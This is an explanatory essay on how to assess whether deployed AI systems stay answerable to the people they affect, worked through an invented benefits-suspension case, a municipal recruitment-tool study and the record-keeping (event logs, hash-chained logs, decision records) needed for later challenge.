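# Assessing whether deployed AI systems remain answerable to the people they affect

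## What does it mean for a deployed AI system to be answerable?

An AI system is answerable when the organisation using it must, and can, explain and justify to the people affected what the system did, and correct it. The idea is older than computing. Scholars of government developed it for ministers, officials and public agencies, and since the 1990s philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have applied it to software. A deployed system is one that an organisation already uses on people, so the answers concern what has actually happened to them.

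In an invented case, a benefits agency buys risk scores from a software company. Every month the company's model scores each claim from 0 to 100 for the chance of error or fraud, and the agency suspends any claim above 80 until a caseworker has looked at it. Ruth, who pays her rent out of her benefit, has a claim that scores 86, so her payment stops. She gets a letter with a date and a telephone number but no reason. The caseworker who answers her call can see the score but not what produced it. Nobody finds out until much later that the score was caused by a data feed that matched Ruth to a job held by another woman with the same name and birth date.

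The software company is the provider because it developed the system and supplies it under its own name. The agency is the deployer because it uses the system in its own work. Ruth and the son who lives with her are affected persons, though neither has used the software. A forum, such as an appeals tribunal, is a person or body entitled to ask questions, judge the answers and impose consequences. Ruth herself may not qualify as a forum, because she can ask questions and judge the answers, but her judgement has no consequences unless a body with more power acts on it.

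### Actor, forum, consequences

Much of the later work on AI starts from the definition of accountability in Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens wanted a definition narrow enough to test critics' repeated claims that the European Union suffered from accountability deficits. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences, usually in that order. In Ruth's case, the agency would tell the tribunal what data went into the score and why it treats 80 as grounds for stopping a payment. The tribunal would question the agency on whether a score is reason enough to cut off someone's rent before a person has reviewed the case, then uphold or overturn the suspension.

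Scholars disagree about whether the definition should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens argues that the possibility of a sanction, more than its actual use, distinguishes being held to account from providing information voluntarily. But the word "sanction" would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get people their money back, so the definition uses the softer "may face consequences". Those consequences can include a forum blocking or amending the decision itself, which is what Ruth wants, since a fine would do little for her.

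Bovens's definition also concerns conduct that has already happened. If the agency consulted claimants' groups before it bought the score, that was participation and may have been good, but it gave nobody an account of what happened to Ruth.

"Answerability" also has a narrower sense. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the word only for the first step, giving reasons. The wider sense, which also covers questioning and its consequences, suits affected people better, since being given a reason does not improve Ruth's position if she cannot dispute it. Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023) use the term in a similar way in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, where they define accountability as a relation of answerability and ask what must be in place for that relation to exist.

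They find three conditions. The first is authority recognition, which runs both ways. The people on whose behalf the actor works grant it authority, and the actor accepts that a forum will hold it to account for how it used that authority. Without this, any report the actor makes is voluntary. The second is interrogation, which means scrutiny from outside. An agency that reviews its own threshold in private and finds it satisfactory has not answered to anyone, however conscientious it may be. The third is limitation of power, which means that the forum's monitoring and evaluation constrain what the actor can do with the task it received.

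The agency meets the first condition, since it accepts that the tribunal may question it. It is less clear that the provider does, because it accepts questions from the agency, which pays it, but has never accepted any from Ruth. In *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, Loi and Spielkamp (2021) treat answerability as having two sides, one party's capacity and willingness to reveal its reasons and the other's entitlement to request them. They argue that answerability exists only in form if bought-in software serves aims of its designer that the administration does not share, and the public can demand answers from the administration but not from the developer.

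Novelli and colleagues also break the relation into seven features: its context, the range of conduct it covers, the agent, the forum, the standard, the process and the implications. Their example is a bank that uses AI to grant loans. The bank is accountable to a customer for its creditworthiness algorithm, on the ground that the data were discriminatory, through a request for explanation that may end in a revision. Ruth's case fits the same frame with one awkward blank, the standard. Nobody at the agency ever settled how reliable a score has to be before it stops a payment, so a tribunal that found the score wrong one time in five would have nothing to hold the figure against. (What each role is entitled to ask can be worked out more formally.)

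### Who gives the answer

On most accounts, the organisation is answerable, through its people, and the software is not. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026), for example, states that accountability must not shift to the AI itself. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) adds that the people who answer need both discretion and something to lose, and extends this requirement to whatever vendors and consultancies contribute. The caseworker on Ruth's call does not meet it, because she can take the blame but cannot change the outcome. Treating the agency as a single actor helps because, as Bovens points out, a forum can then go directly to the organisation without first working out which official did what.

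Software's lack of understanding is only part of the philosophical argument against making it the party that answers. *Find the Gap* (Vallor and Vierkant, 2024) argues that demanding answers works on people because they are vulnerable to the demand: they can feel shame, lose standing, and learn. A model is not vulnerable in this way. The paper adds that the people around an AI system are often barely vulnerable either, because large organisations spread the work so thinly that no one in them has any relationship with the person harmed, so naming the agency as the party that answers is only a first step.

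There is still a serious case for letting the software take part in answering, and it starts with people who cannot get anyone to speak to them. *Answerability by Design in Sociotechnical Systems* (Keküllüoğlu, Hatherall and colleagues, 2023) describes a real patient, Kathryn, whose hospital stopped her opioid medication after another company's software gave her a high addiction-risk score. The software had counted her sick dogs' prescriptions as hers. It drew on data from pharmacies, other healthcare providers and the state, and Kathryn had no way to make any of those involved answer.

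The Edinburgh group proposes a mediator chatbot that works in stages. It explains the decision and lets the person correct the facts, then passes on a request to change the decision, then negotiates a remedy such as compensation or a promise to alter the algorithm. In their worked example, the chatbot matches questions from a patient, Kathryn, to a prepared set and answers from a store of facts. When she disputes the prescriptions, it connects her to a member of staff, and the hospital checks the record and restarts her treatment. The demonstration is scripted rather than a trial with patients, and hospital staff make every important decision in it. Hatherall (2023), in *Exploring stakeholder perspectives on autonomous systems answerability*, likewise describes the mediator's purpose as helping responsible humans overcome the structural gaps that keep them from answering.

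*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) goes a step further in language, though perhaps not in substance. It diagrams accountability as a chain of states in which someone delegates a task to an AI agent, a forum requests an explanation, the agent responds, the two sides debate, and the forum judges and imposes a sanction, after which the AI is updated. The AI is the actor in this diagram. But where Kun describes how such a mechanism would work, the forum questions "a responsible party", and the examples are developers, policymakers and companies.

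*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) treats the software itself as answerable. In its fictional earthquake relief mission, a supervisor asks a delivery robot why it arrived hours late. The robot had met an obstacle missing from its map, and the supervisor asks why it did not request a new aerial survey. The robot reports that its rule is to request one only if the mission has high priority and the map is at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The supervisor lowers the minimum map age to one hour for every robot. The robot's answer was good because it led directly to this fix.

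It was also easy to trust, because the robot did run on the rule it reported. Systems built on language models offer no such guarantee, and Vallor and Vierkant note that they often confabulate when a user challenges them to explain their own mistakes. Sparrow et al. (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, worry that if no one can hold a machine responsible for its outputs, this limits when those outputs can serve as reasons for belief. Those outputs include the machine's account of its own conduct. *Follow the Norm* (2026) notes that users increasingly treat AI systems as accountable persons, so Ruth might well mistake a chatbot's fluent reply for one from the agency.

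*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the case where this division of labour fails because nobody can find an autonomous agent's owner. The paper argues that it would then be useful to have ways of holding the AI itself, or some entity tied to it, accountable. This problem does not arise for a benefits agency with an address and a budget. Software can do much of the informing and some of the debating, provided someone can check its reports against a record. The judgement must still fall on a body that can restore the payment and bear the consequences of having stopped it.

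### What answerability is not

Four neighbouring ideas often stand in for answerability, and an organisation can have any of them without it.

Transparency is the availability of information about a system. If the agency publishes the score's inputs and error rates on its website, Ruth can read them, but no one has to reply to her. Bovens distinguishes transparency from accountability on this basis, since openness supplies forums with material but does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In a review of the evidence that Cranefield and Oren summarise, the political scientist Jonathan Fox concluded that neither transparency nor accountability necessarily produces the other.

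An explainable system is one whose workings people can understand. If the caseworker's screen listed the factors that pushed Ruth's score up, with "undeclared second job" at the top, Ruth would know the cause and know that it was false, but the caseworker would still have no way to act on that. A cause is also different from a justification. The list explains why Ruth scored 86, but not why the agency thinks an 86 warrants stopping the rent. That question is for the agency, which could answer it even if nobody could interpret the model. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) sensibly argues that making an executive reconstruct every model operation would be neither feasible nor necessarily informative.

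*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) defines auditability as a system's capacity to undergo systematic, independent evaluation against set standards. The provider in Ruth's case might keep excellent logs and pass a yearly internal audit whose results go to its board. Verma and colleagues observe that organisations rarely share such results with outsiders. Even a published audit tends to describe a pattern across cases. The news organisation ProPublica found racial bias in COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending, but such a finding, however important, does not oblige anyone to explain an individual defendant's score to them.

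Liability concerns who pays or is punished. The agency could settle with Ruth for the missed payments, admit nothing, and leave the other woman's job on her file. There can also be an answer without liability. After the first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself in 1996, causing about $370 million in direct losses, an inquiry board traced the failure to a number too large for its format in a routine that served no purpose after lift-off. The European Space Agency got a thorough answer and changed its engineering, but Kroll (2020), in *Accountability in Computer Systems*, notes that no individual or team was held directly responsible.

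This last distinction matters because organisations resist giving answers that sound like confessions. Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that a person can owe an answer without being at fault. A lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck still owes the parents an account of what happened and what care he took, because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against it. Proof of care may clear him, which it could not do under strict liability. Many philosophers reject the example, holding that people answer only for what reflects their own judgement. The dispute matters less for the agency, since somebody there did judge that 80 was the right cutoff. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) similarly holds that the responsible party first owes an answer and faces blame only if that answer fails.

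### Why "remain"

An agency that can answer for a system at launch can lose that ability later without anyone deciding to give it up. Suppose the tribunal hears Ruth's appeal fourteen months after the suspension. The provider has retrained its model twice and kept only the latest version, so nobody can run her claim through the version that produced the 86. The agency has changed its supplier of employment data. The official who chose 80 has left without recording the reason for that choice.

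None of this is unusual. Bovens observed that people in organisations add rules of their own and often leave before those rules take effect or are seen to fail, leaving behind "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". AI systems bring further changes, and even a model that nobody modifies can go wrong because the conditions it was built for change. In the earthquake scenario, a drone falls from the sky on a cold day. Its battery check ignored temperature, probably because it came from a warm country where the omission did no harm.

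So part of an answer has to exist before anyone asks for it. This is why Kroll makes record-keeping the practical core of accountability, covering both how a system ran and how its makers built it.

### Four things to test

An answerability test is a single check of whether one part of answerability works in a deployed system. An assessment is a set of these tests with a reasoned conclusion. Four parts are suited to testing: records, monitoring, review and revision.

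The informing stage draws on records. For Ruth, they would have to show the data, the model version, the threshold, the person with authority over it, and the grounds. The grounds are easily left out. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* lists as one type of failure a record that identifies who signed but doesn't explain what they accepted and why.

Monitoring means measuring a system, its use and its effects after deployment. It is part of answerability because a forum can only ask about harm that someone has noticed, and many people in Ruth's position never ring the number on the letter. If the data feed mixes up claimants who have common names, the agency should be able to find out without waiting for each of them to complain.

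Review covers the debating and the judging. The assessment should establish whether someone who can overturn the suspension looks at the facts Ruth disputes or only reads the 86 back to her.

Revision is a change to the model, rule, data or procedure that produced a decision. Organisations easily confuse it with reversal, which overturns one decision after a challenge. The agency may restore Ruth's payment within the week, but it has revised nothing if next month's data feed gives her the other woman's job again. Work on public services that Cranefield and Oren draw on makes a similar distinction, listing redress for the person wronged separately from a guarantee that the wrong will not recur. Kun likewise makes updating the AI a separate step after the sanction, since the process is meant to improve later conduct. A revision can also do damage. In the earthquake story, the supervisor gets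 fresher maps by postponing the drones' maintenance, and several drones stop working a few days later.

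## Which questions should the system be able to answer, and for whom?

An assessment needs a list of questions before any tests, because it is hard to judge whether a record is good enough without knowing what people will want to look up in it. Ruth wants to know why her rent money stopped. The tribunal wants to know whether the agency had a sound reason for cutting people off at a threshold of 80, and the agency's managers may want to know how many other claimants the data feed has matched to the wrong person. A log of every data match, with nothing about the threshold, would help the managers a lot but the tribunal very little.

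*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) sets out a formal way to check a list of questions against a system. It treats transparency as a relation between a system and a role, rather than a property of the system alone. A role is a group of people with the same rights or responsibilities towards a decision, such as candidates or recruiters. A system is transparent to a role to the degree that its structure can settle the role's legitimate questions, which cover what those people need to know to use their rights or meet their responsibilities. The same hiring tool can therefore be transparent to a recruiter and opaque to the candidate she turns down.

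Their "answerability" is narrower than an organisation's duty and ability to answer. It means that the information needed to settle a question exists somewhere in the process and, in the fuller version, that the person asking can get it. This has to come first, because even a helpful person on the telephone can't give a reason for the 80 if nobody recorded one.

### A map of the decision

The method starts with a map called an information flow network. It has sites, where information rests (a CV, a score, a shortlist), and channels, the steps that turn the information at one site into the information at the next. A channel can be a piece of software, a meeting or a manager making up her mind. Information runs one way only, so the map has no loops. Here is a simplified version of a hiring process from the paper, with sites in capitals and channels beside the lines:

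```
APPLICANTS
    |   filter on hard requirements
ELIGIBLE CANDIDATES
    |   chat interview
ANSWERS
    |   scoring by software, or by a person
SCORE FOR EACH QUESTION
    |   totalling and ranking
RANKED LIST          (the provider's tool ends here)
    |   selection meeting
SHORTLIST
    |   tests, interview, references, final choice
PERSON HIRED
```

An assessor can break any channel down into a smaller network, as long as something is known about what happens inside it. For example, the tool turns applicants into a ranked list, and an assessor can divide that process into filtering the applicants, interviewing them and scoring their answers.

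The paper takes its account of questions from inquisitive semantics, which defines a question by the answers that would settle it. Each possible answer corresponds to a set of networks in which it is true. The system fully settles the question if everything known about it fits exactly one answer, and partly settles it if at least one answer is ruled out. Some questions fail before this test applies because they assume something false, as when a candidate asks what people at the selection meeting thought of her and there was no meeting.

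The answer to "Does the tool use my CV in scoring?" is no, because the developers deliberately left out any path from the CV to the score. "Is the scoring automatic?" is harder to answer, since the design contains three automated routes and one human one, and the design alone doesn't show which route a given candidate's answers took. "How does the software score free text?" can't be answered from the map, because it doesn't show what happens inside that channel.

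Finding out what happened to one candidate requires the trace, which is the network with every site filled in for a single run, because the network alone shows only how a run is supposed to go. Checking for consistent treatment requires many traces, and answering "What would I have scored if I had answered differently?" requires running the changed answer through the scoring step. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that affected people should have access to this last kind of test, since a score of 0.73 against a threshold of 0.80 permits an exact check that human judgement rarely allows. It proposes that licensed representatives do the testing in high-risk areas, without the provider having to disclose the model's internals.

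Brännström and colleagues use these pieces to define three kinds of answerability. Structural answerability means that a question can be answered from the network alone. Compositional answerability concerns questions that span two organisations, when the provider's network is inside the deployer's. Role-dependent answerability also depends on who is asking. A role is a triple, ⟨Q, S, V⟩, where Q is the set of questions a person in that role has, S is the part of the design they know, and V is the part of actual runs they can read. The system is transparent to the role if S is enough to answer every design question in Q and V is enough to answer every question about runs.

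Under a cautious rule, someone who can see only some of the factors behind a result may not attribute the result to those factors, because a hidden one could have overridden them. If a caseworker sees six factors on her screen and a seventh is undisclosed, she does not know why Ruth scored 86, however convincing the six look.

### The municipal recruitment tool

The paper applies the method to a municipality that had commissioned an assessment of a commercial recruitment tool it was considering. The assessors held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and the provider's representatives. They read the municipality's policies and the provider's compliance documents, drew the maps, and checked them with the interviewees. They used people's professional responsibilities as a stand-in for their obligations rather than trying to untangle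 all the applicable law. This produced 24 sample questions across five roles: candidate, recruiter, hiring manager, HR manager, and appeals assessor (the person who examines a challenged decision).

The municipality could have used the tool in three ways. The tool could filter applications on hard requirements, leaving staff to assess everyone who passed. It could score and rank the candidates before staff met to draw up the shortlist. Or it could make the shortlist itself, so that only people above a cut-off went on to tests and interviews. The table shows how the answers to six of the questions differ across these uses, even though the software is the same.

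| Question and who asks it | Before the tool | Tool filters | Tool scores, staff shortlist | Tool shortlists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At what step was I eliminated? (candidate) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How did the criteria affect my outcome? (candidate) | Yes, through another role | Yes, through another role | Partly, through another role | Partly, through another role |
| Does this candidate meet the criteria? (recruiter) | Yes | Yes | Partly | No, for those below the cut-off |
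| Which steps touch personal data, and can we trace it? (HR manager) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| What was the decision based on? (appeals assessor) | Yes, through another role | Yes, through another role | Partly | Partly |
| Do the records show that staff followed the procedure? (appeals assessor) | No | No | Partly | Partly |

Much of the trouble had two causes. One was that outside evaluators, rather than software, scored a minority of candidates, and the output of the provider's tool did not show which ones. The provider's documentation described the rule for sending answers to a person, so an assessor who read only that documentation might have marked the item as satisfied. But a recruiter who received a score would assume that software had produced it. The HR manager could not trace personal data for the same reason, since some of it went to outsourced scorers whom the interface never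 mentioned.

The other cause was the municipality's own selection meeting, which left little record except rough scores and personal notes even before the tool was introduced. The tool improves the last row of the table, presumably because software leaves more of a record than a conversation does.

After the assessment, the municipality introduced logging for informal decisions, and the provider had to disclose which candidates its human evaluators had scored. These changes are the most persuasive part of the case because each one helped people in several roles. The verdicts deserve more caution because they concern one municipality and a tool not yet in use, both organisations were keen to cooperate, and no rejected candidate asked any questions. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that did the paid assessment.

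### "Why was I rejected?"

Suppose the municipality lets the tool score candidates and keeps the staff meeting. Daniel applies for a senior post, sits the chat interview and is rejected. He wants to know why, but that question is too broad to look up directly, so the first step is to find the stage at which he was eliminated. If he lacked a hard requirement, such as a licence, the answer is short because the requirement is in the design and the trace shows that he didn't meet it.

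Suppose Daniel passed the filter but missed the shortlist. The selection meeting removed him, and if nobody wrote down the discussion, the reasons people gave are lost. But the inputs to the meeting survive. His place in the ranking came from a total calculated from his scores on each question. Daniel can see only the total, but the recruiter can see every score, so she could tell him that he lost most of his marks on two questions about managing budgets.

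Before the provider agreed to disclose the human route, the recruiter could not have said whether software or human evaluators gave those marks. The difference matters because the software scored each answer separately, while the human evaluators took earlier answers into account. Brännström and colleagues imagine an appeals assessor who finds sixteen highly competent answers with uniformly low scores. She can see that something is wrong, but not who or what produced the scores, or how.

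If the scoring step was software, the provider could in principle run a better answer through it and report the new score. The tool as assessed gave staff no proper way to do this. Even with a higher score, Daniel would not know whether he would have made the shortlist, because that also depended on the meeting and the other candidates.

The budget questions came from an interview template, which the provider and the municipality built from the municipality's job profile. If Daniel objects that the post involves no budgets, no score can address his objection, and someone at the municipality has to defend the profile.

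With an automatic cut-off, the route is much shorter. Daniel falls below it and no meeting considers him, so if he asks who at the municipality found him unsuitable, it can't truthfully name anyone.

### What affected people ask

The municipal list includes five questions a candidate might ask, about the outcome, the criteria, the effect of those criteria, what would have changed the result, and what happened in the assessment. The paper presents the list as illustrative, and the only interviewees it names are staff and provider representatives, so a candidate might well have added other questions.

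In *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) let people choose their own questions. They asked each of 24 people with little or no experience of AI to vote on whether to adopt one of two systems, either a score predicting job-seekers' chances of employment, which Austria developed but never launched, or a health wristband for older people. The participants included job-seekers, employment counsellors, retired people and care workers. For 15 minutes they asked whatever they liked, and for another 15 they could also use a bank of questions that earlier researchers had collected from AI practitioners.

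The resulting XAI (explainable AI) Novice Question Bank adds questions that the practitioners' bank lacked. Participants asked why anyone wanted the system, who was responsible for it, whether using it was right, what it cost, and how it would affect dealings between counsellor and job-seeker. One asked, "What are the options for correction?" Another wanted to see the results of any analysis of them and to know whether there was a right of appeal. The municipal candidate's five questions include none of these.

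The counts do not clearly show that lay people mostly want technical detail. Of 388 questions, 187 concerned technical specifications, but many of those came only after participants had seen the practitioners' question bank. The voting task probably had the opposite effect, encouraging questions about purpose, since someone deciding whether to adopt a system has more reason to ask what it is for than someone it has already turned down.

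*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the Canadian government's impact assessment of its visa triage system with what applicants wrote on Reddit, and the comparison suggests further gaps. The official form has 65 questions about risk and 41 about reducing it. Applicants wanted to know how much money was enough, how long they would wait, and whether their nationality counted. One wrote that Canada had refused a friend a transit visa for insufficient funds, although the friend had reported C$1,500 for a layover of about four hours. The assessment rated the effect on rights and freedoms as little or none, while applicants wrote about weddings, job offers and a baby due in November.

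Reddit users are not a representative sample, and only about 5% of the posts collected were on relevant topics, so the study shows that people ask these questions but not how many do. The study also shows that the map has to cover more than the software, because Canada's system automates some favourable findings but leaves every refusal to an officer. An applicant who asks "Why?" is therefore mostly asking about the officer's reasons.

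Some questions concern what happens before any scoring. A job-seeker in *Let's Get You Hired* (2025) suspected, after vague rejections, that some openings were meant for internal candidates. Other questions concern who decides. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job-seekers to choose between pairs of invented hiring systems. Human involvement in the decision raised the chance that they chose a system by about 27 percentage points, the option of human re-review after rejection by 16, an explanation by 13 and an independent bias audit by 7. These are stated choices about hypothetical systems, but they are a good reason to include "Did a person decide?" and "Can someone look again?" alongside "Why?".

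Asking affected people also has a weakness, because they cannot ask about a step they do not know exists. A candidate who has just chatted with an AI interviewer may think it judged each reply during the conversation, but in the municipal tool the scoring happened separately, after the conversation. Applicants in *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026) likewise expected AI interviews to be responsive and personalised, and were disappointed. Several of Schmude's participants felt that they were missing something but could not say what.

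Staff have the same trouble. *Modeling Fairness in Recruitment AI via Information Flow* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2025), an earlier study of a recruitment firm, found that recruiters did not know their matching tool discarded the job description they had entered whenever the client had supplied one. A list of questions therefore needs to draw on both the map and the people, since each supplies questions that the other does not.

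### What the method leaves out

The method does not test whether recipients understand the answers. Brännström and colleagues set understanding aside, arguing that a true answer has to exist before anyone can explain it well. That is reasonable, but it leaves a large problem. In the study by Schmude and colleagues, participants got half an hour of spoken answers to their own questions, and most rated their understanding the same afterwards. Six rated it lower, perhaps because they had discovered how little they knew, while nine became more confident about their vote.

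The method also does not test whether anyone gives the answer. For three of the candidate's five questions, even the best verdict means only that someone else could answer, and that person may be busy, unwilling or under instructions to say nothing. The method does not determine which roles and questions to include, so if an assessor forgets Ruth's son, it will not correct the omission.

### Drawing up the list

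The studies together suggest a workable procedure.

1. Map the whole decision, from the first piece of information to the effect on the person, including what staff do before and after the software runs. Interview people at both the provider and the deployer about their own part. AEQUITAS, the research project that hosted the recruitment-firm study, recommends at least two interviews with overlapping subject matter, or a session afterwards to check the map.

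2. List the roles. Begin with everyone who has a right or duty connected with the decision, then add the people it touches who never use the system. In Ruth's case that means her son, and also the woman with the same name, whose job is now on a stranger's file.

3. Collect each role's questions from two directions. Rights and duties supply some, since a right to an explanation, for instance, implies a question about reasons. Complaints, call notes, online forums and interviews supply others. In interviews, let people ask freely before showing them any prepared list, because a list steers them towards its own topics.

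4. Split broad questions until each part has a recognisable kind of answer, and note what it would take to settle it: the design, the trace of one case, a rerun with changed facts, a pattern across many cases, or a reason that only a person can give. "Why did my payment stop?" becomes at least "What data produced the 86?", "Would it have been below 80 without the job?" and "Why 80?".

5. For each part, find the site that holds the answer, the role that can read it, and the role that owes the reply. The rerun for Ruth would need the provider's old model, but she has no dealings with the provider, so the agency has to obtain the result and tell her. Then mark the question as answerable, partly answerable or blocked.

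6. Keep the blocked questions on the list, since they are the ones most likely to lead to a repair. Show the list to outsiders with a stake in the matter. When AEQUITAS brought in a union representative and a human rights activist, they challenged the modellers' definition of bias, which the firm's own people had let pass. Repeat the exercise whenever the deployer moves the tool to a different place in its process, even if the provider has not changed a line of code.

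## What must be recorded so that a decision can be explained and challenged later?

When Ruth's appeal reaches the tribunal, the agency may well produce a log showing that the model scored her claim 86 at 6:10 one morning and that the payment system stopped her benefit four seconds later. Even if the log is accurate, the tribunal won't know who decided that scores above 80 should stop payments, why they chose 80, or what the agency thought a score of 86 proved.

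That log is an event log, an automatic, time-stamped record of what a system received, did and returned. A decision record covers a single decision and sets out its grounds, rule, authority and limits, and how to challenge it. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) argues that organisations usually keep the evidence and the outcome but often lose the step between them, and that later readers then infer more from the outcome than it supports. For example, a caseworker who finds "suspended" on Ruth's file next year may assume that somebody found fraud.

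Brandes's test requires a decision record only if something was unsettled. If Ruth had written that she was moving abroad and wanted her benefit to end, the log would have been enough.

Records matter here because much of what a forum wants to judge cannot be checked in advance and has to be judged afterwards, from whatever records exist. Kroll explains that engineers normally fix a rule first and then verify that the system follows it. The agency could easily check "stop every claim above 80" that way. But people can reasonably dispute whether a score is reason enough to stop someone's rent money, and nobody wrote the rule that produced the model's score of 86.

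### What the log needs

The table lists what a log of an AI-supported decision should contain, with Ruth's claim as the example.

| Item | In Ruth's case | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Her claim data and the job record, with the fields that linked them | Nobody can see that the link was only a name and a birth date |
| Output | The 86, and what the caseworker's screen displayed | The agency can't show what its staff had in front of them |
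| Model version | The version that scored her claim that month | A rerun on a later model may give a different score |
| Policy version | "Stop above 80", with the date it took effect | Nobody can tell whether 80 was the rule that day |
| Tools called | The query to the employment-data supplier, and the reply | The supplier's error looks like the model's |
| Human edits | Who opened the case, what they changed, and why | A considered approval looks the same as a reflexive click |
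| Time | The time of each step | Nobody can tell whether a person looked before the rent was due |

A system built on a language model needs a few more records, because staff can change its behaviour without changing the model. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations keep dated versions of the instructions given to the model, the document index it searches, the tools it can call and its safety rules. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's own underwriters later call unsuitable for the customer. To investigate, the bank has to know which model and instructions were in use that day and who approved them. The paper notes that in many real deployments this information is spread over experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads.

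The log also has to record what people actually did. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call this essential because everyday practice drifts from written procedure. Under the agency's procedure, a caseworker looks at every suspended claim, but only a record of a named caseworker opening Ruth's file on a particular day can show that this happened in her case.

### Altered entries and missing entries

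A log is poor evidence if the agency can quietly edit it. Hash-chaining makes later edits visible. A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length, a kind of fingerprint, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. In a chained log, the system calculates each new fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

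fingerprint *n* = H(fingerprint *n* − 1, entry *n*)

A toy version, far too weak for real use, starts from 0. For each entry, it multiplies the previous fingerprint by 10, adds the new score, and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97.

| Score in the log | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone later changes Ruth's 86 to 68 |
|---|---|---|
| 86 (Ruth) | 86 | 68 |
| 41 | 28 | 42 |
| 92 | 81 | 27 |

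The change to Ruth's entry alters every fingerprint after it. Someone with full control of the log could recalculate them all, so the agency has to deposit the latest fingerprint, perhaps every night, with a body it does not control. If the tribunal's office holds the fingerprint 81 and the log now ends in 27, somebody has changed the log since that fingerprint was deposited.

The chain protects only what went into it. If the scoring system failed one morning and staff suspended claims by hand from a spreadsheet, none of those suspensions would enter the log, and every fingerprint would still match. The chain would also preserve the wrong job on Ruth's claim. Brandes relies here on a result by Zhao and colleagues, who showed that a record written only by the party under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing.

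Finding omissions in the log requires a second record kept by someone else, such as the bank's list of the agency's payments. If that list shows that 412 regular claimants went unpaid in June, but the log contains only 395 suspensions, the agency must account for the other 17 people.

### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes calls a decision record sufficient if it is truthful and if a reader, using only the record and the material it cites, can explain why the decision came out as it did, determine the limits of what anyone may rely on it for, re-derive it (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it.

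Ten questions follow from those four uses. Each belongs in the record if leaving it unanswered would prevent the reader from doing at least one of the four things, even with the other nine answered. The example below uses invented details to show how the agency might have filled in the record on the day it stopped Ruth's payment, before anyone knew about the other woman.

| Question | Needed to | Entry |
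|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | explain, re-derive, challenge | The provider's model, version 4.2, rated this claim 86 out of 100 for the chance of error or fraud. |
| Why was it not already settled? | explain, bound | The claimant declared no job and the employment feed lists one. Nobody has asked her about it. |
| On what material? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Claim form, payment history, employment feed. The feed matched her on name and birth date only. |
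| Who or what decided? | explain, challenge | The payment system, automatically, under a rule owned by the head of payments. No person looked at the claim first. |
| Under which rule, applied how? | explain, re-derive, challenge | Suspension rule, version 3: stop any claim above 80 until a caseworker has looked at it. Reason for choosing 80: none on file. |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | all four | Whole benefit suspended from 2 June until a caseworker has looked. The rule sets no deadline. |
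| What does the status not establish? | bound | That she has a job, that she committed fraud, or that she has lost her entitlement. |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | bound, challenge | The job is hers, and the score stays above 80 once any errors are corrected. |
| Can anyone re-derive it? | re-derive | The score, yes, for as long as the provider keeps version 4.2. The choice of 80, no. |
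| On what grounds and where can she challenge it? | challenge | That the job is not hers, that other data are wrong, or that a score is not reason enough. To the claims review team, then the tribunal. |

With this record, Ruth could have told the caseworker on her first call that the job belonged to someone else. The entries that embarrass the agency are also useful, because anyone who had to write "none on file" next to the threshold a few hundred times a month would probably have asked for a reason.

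Software can fill in most of the table. A person has to write the reasons behind the rule, but only once, because the rule is the same for every claimant. The danger is that every entry becomes standard text. This happened with the record format Brandes published, where five example records from different fields all used the same wording about how to challenge the decision. For Ruth, standard text would be enough for the rule and the tribunal's address, but useless for the material and the conditions, because those two entries contain the mistake about her job.

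The agency also has to write the record when it makes the decision. Brandes notes that American courts judge a public agency on the grounds it gave when it acted, and distrust reasons it offers later. A record written for Ruth's hearing, fourteen months after the decision, might be honest, but the tribunal could not tell it from an excuse.

Brandes's format leaves much of the information to other records. Cobbe and colleagues divide the whole process into twelve steps, from buying the system and defining the problem to audits and disclosure. They call a process reviewable if an organisation keeps suitable records at each step, but they don't specify a format for those records. Ojewale and colleagues propose an audit trail that lists changes to a system in a single chronological ledger, with approvals and waivers alongside technical events. In Ruth's case, the reason for the 80 should be in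 the papers from when the agency bought the score. The history of versions 4.1 and 4.2 belongs in the audit trail, and her decision record should point to both.

### What a check can find

Brandes separates four properties, and software can check only the first. Conformance means that a decision record has the right fields, that they are filled in, and that they agree with one another. Adequacy means that the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. Fidelity means that the record is true, which has to be checked against something outside it. Merits concern whether the decision was right. A sufficient record needs adequacy and fidelity, but the decision it documents can still be wrong.

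Brandes tested automatic checks by writing three fictional records, about a label in a dataset, the release of a photograph and a change to a clinical-trial registry, and making 164 copies with one defect each. The simplest check compares a record with a schema, a formal list of the fields it must have. It caught all 51 copies that lacked a required section and none of the other 113, in which Brandes had emptied an answer, deleted a field specific to the subject or made two entries contradict each other. Three further checks caught the rest.

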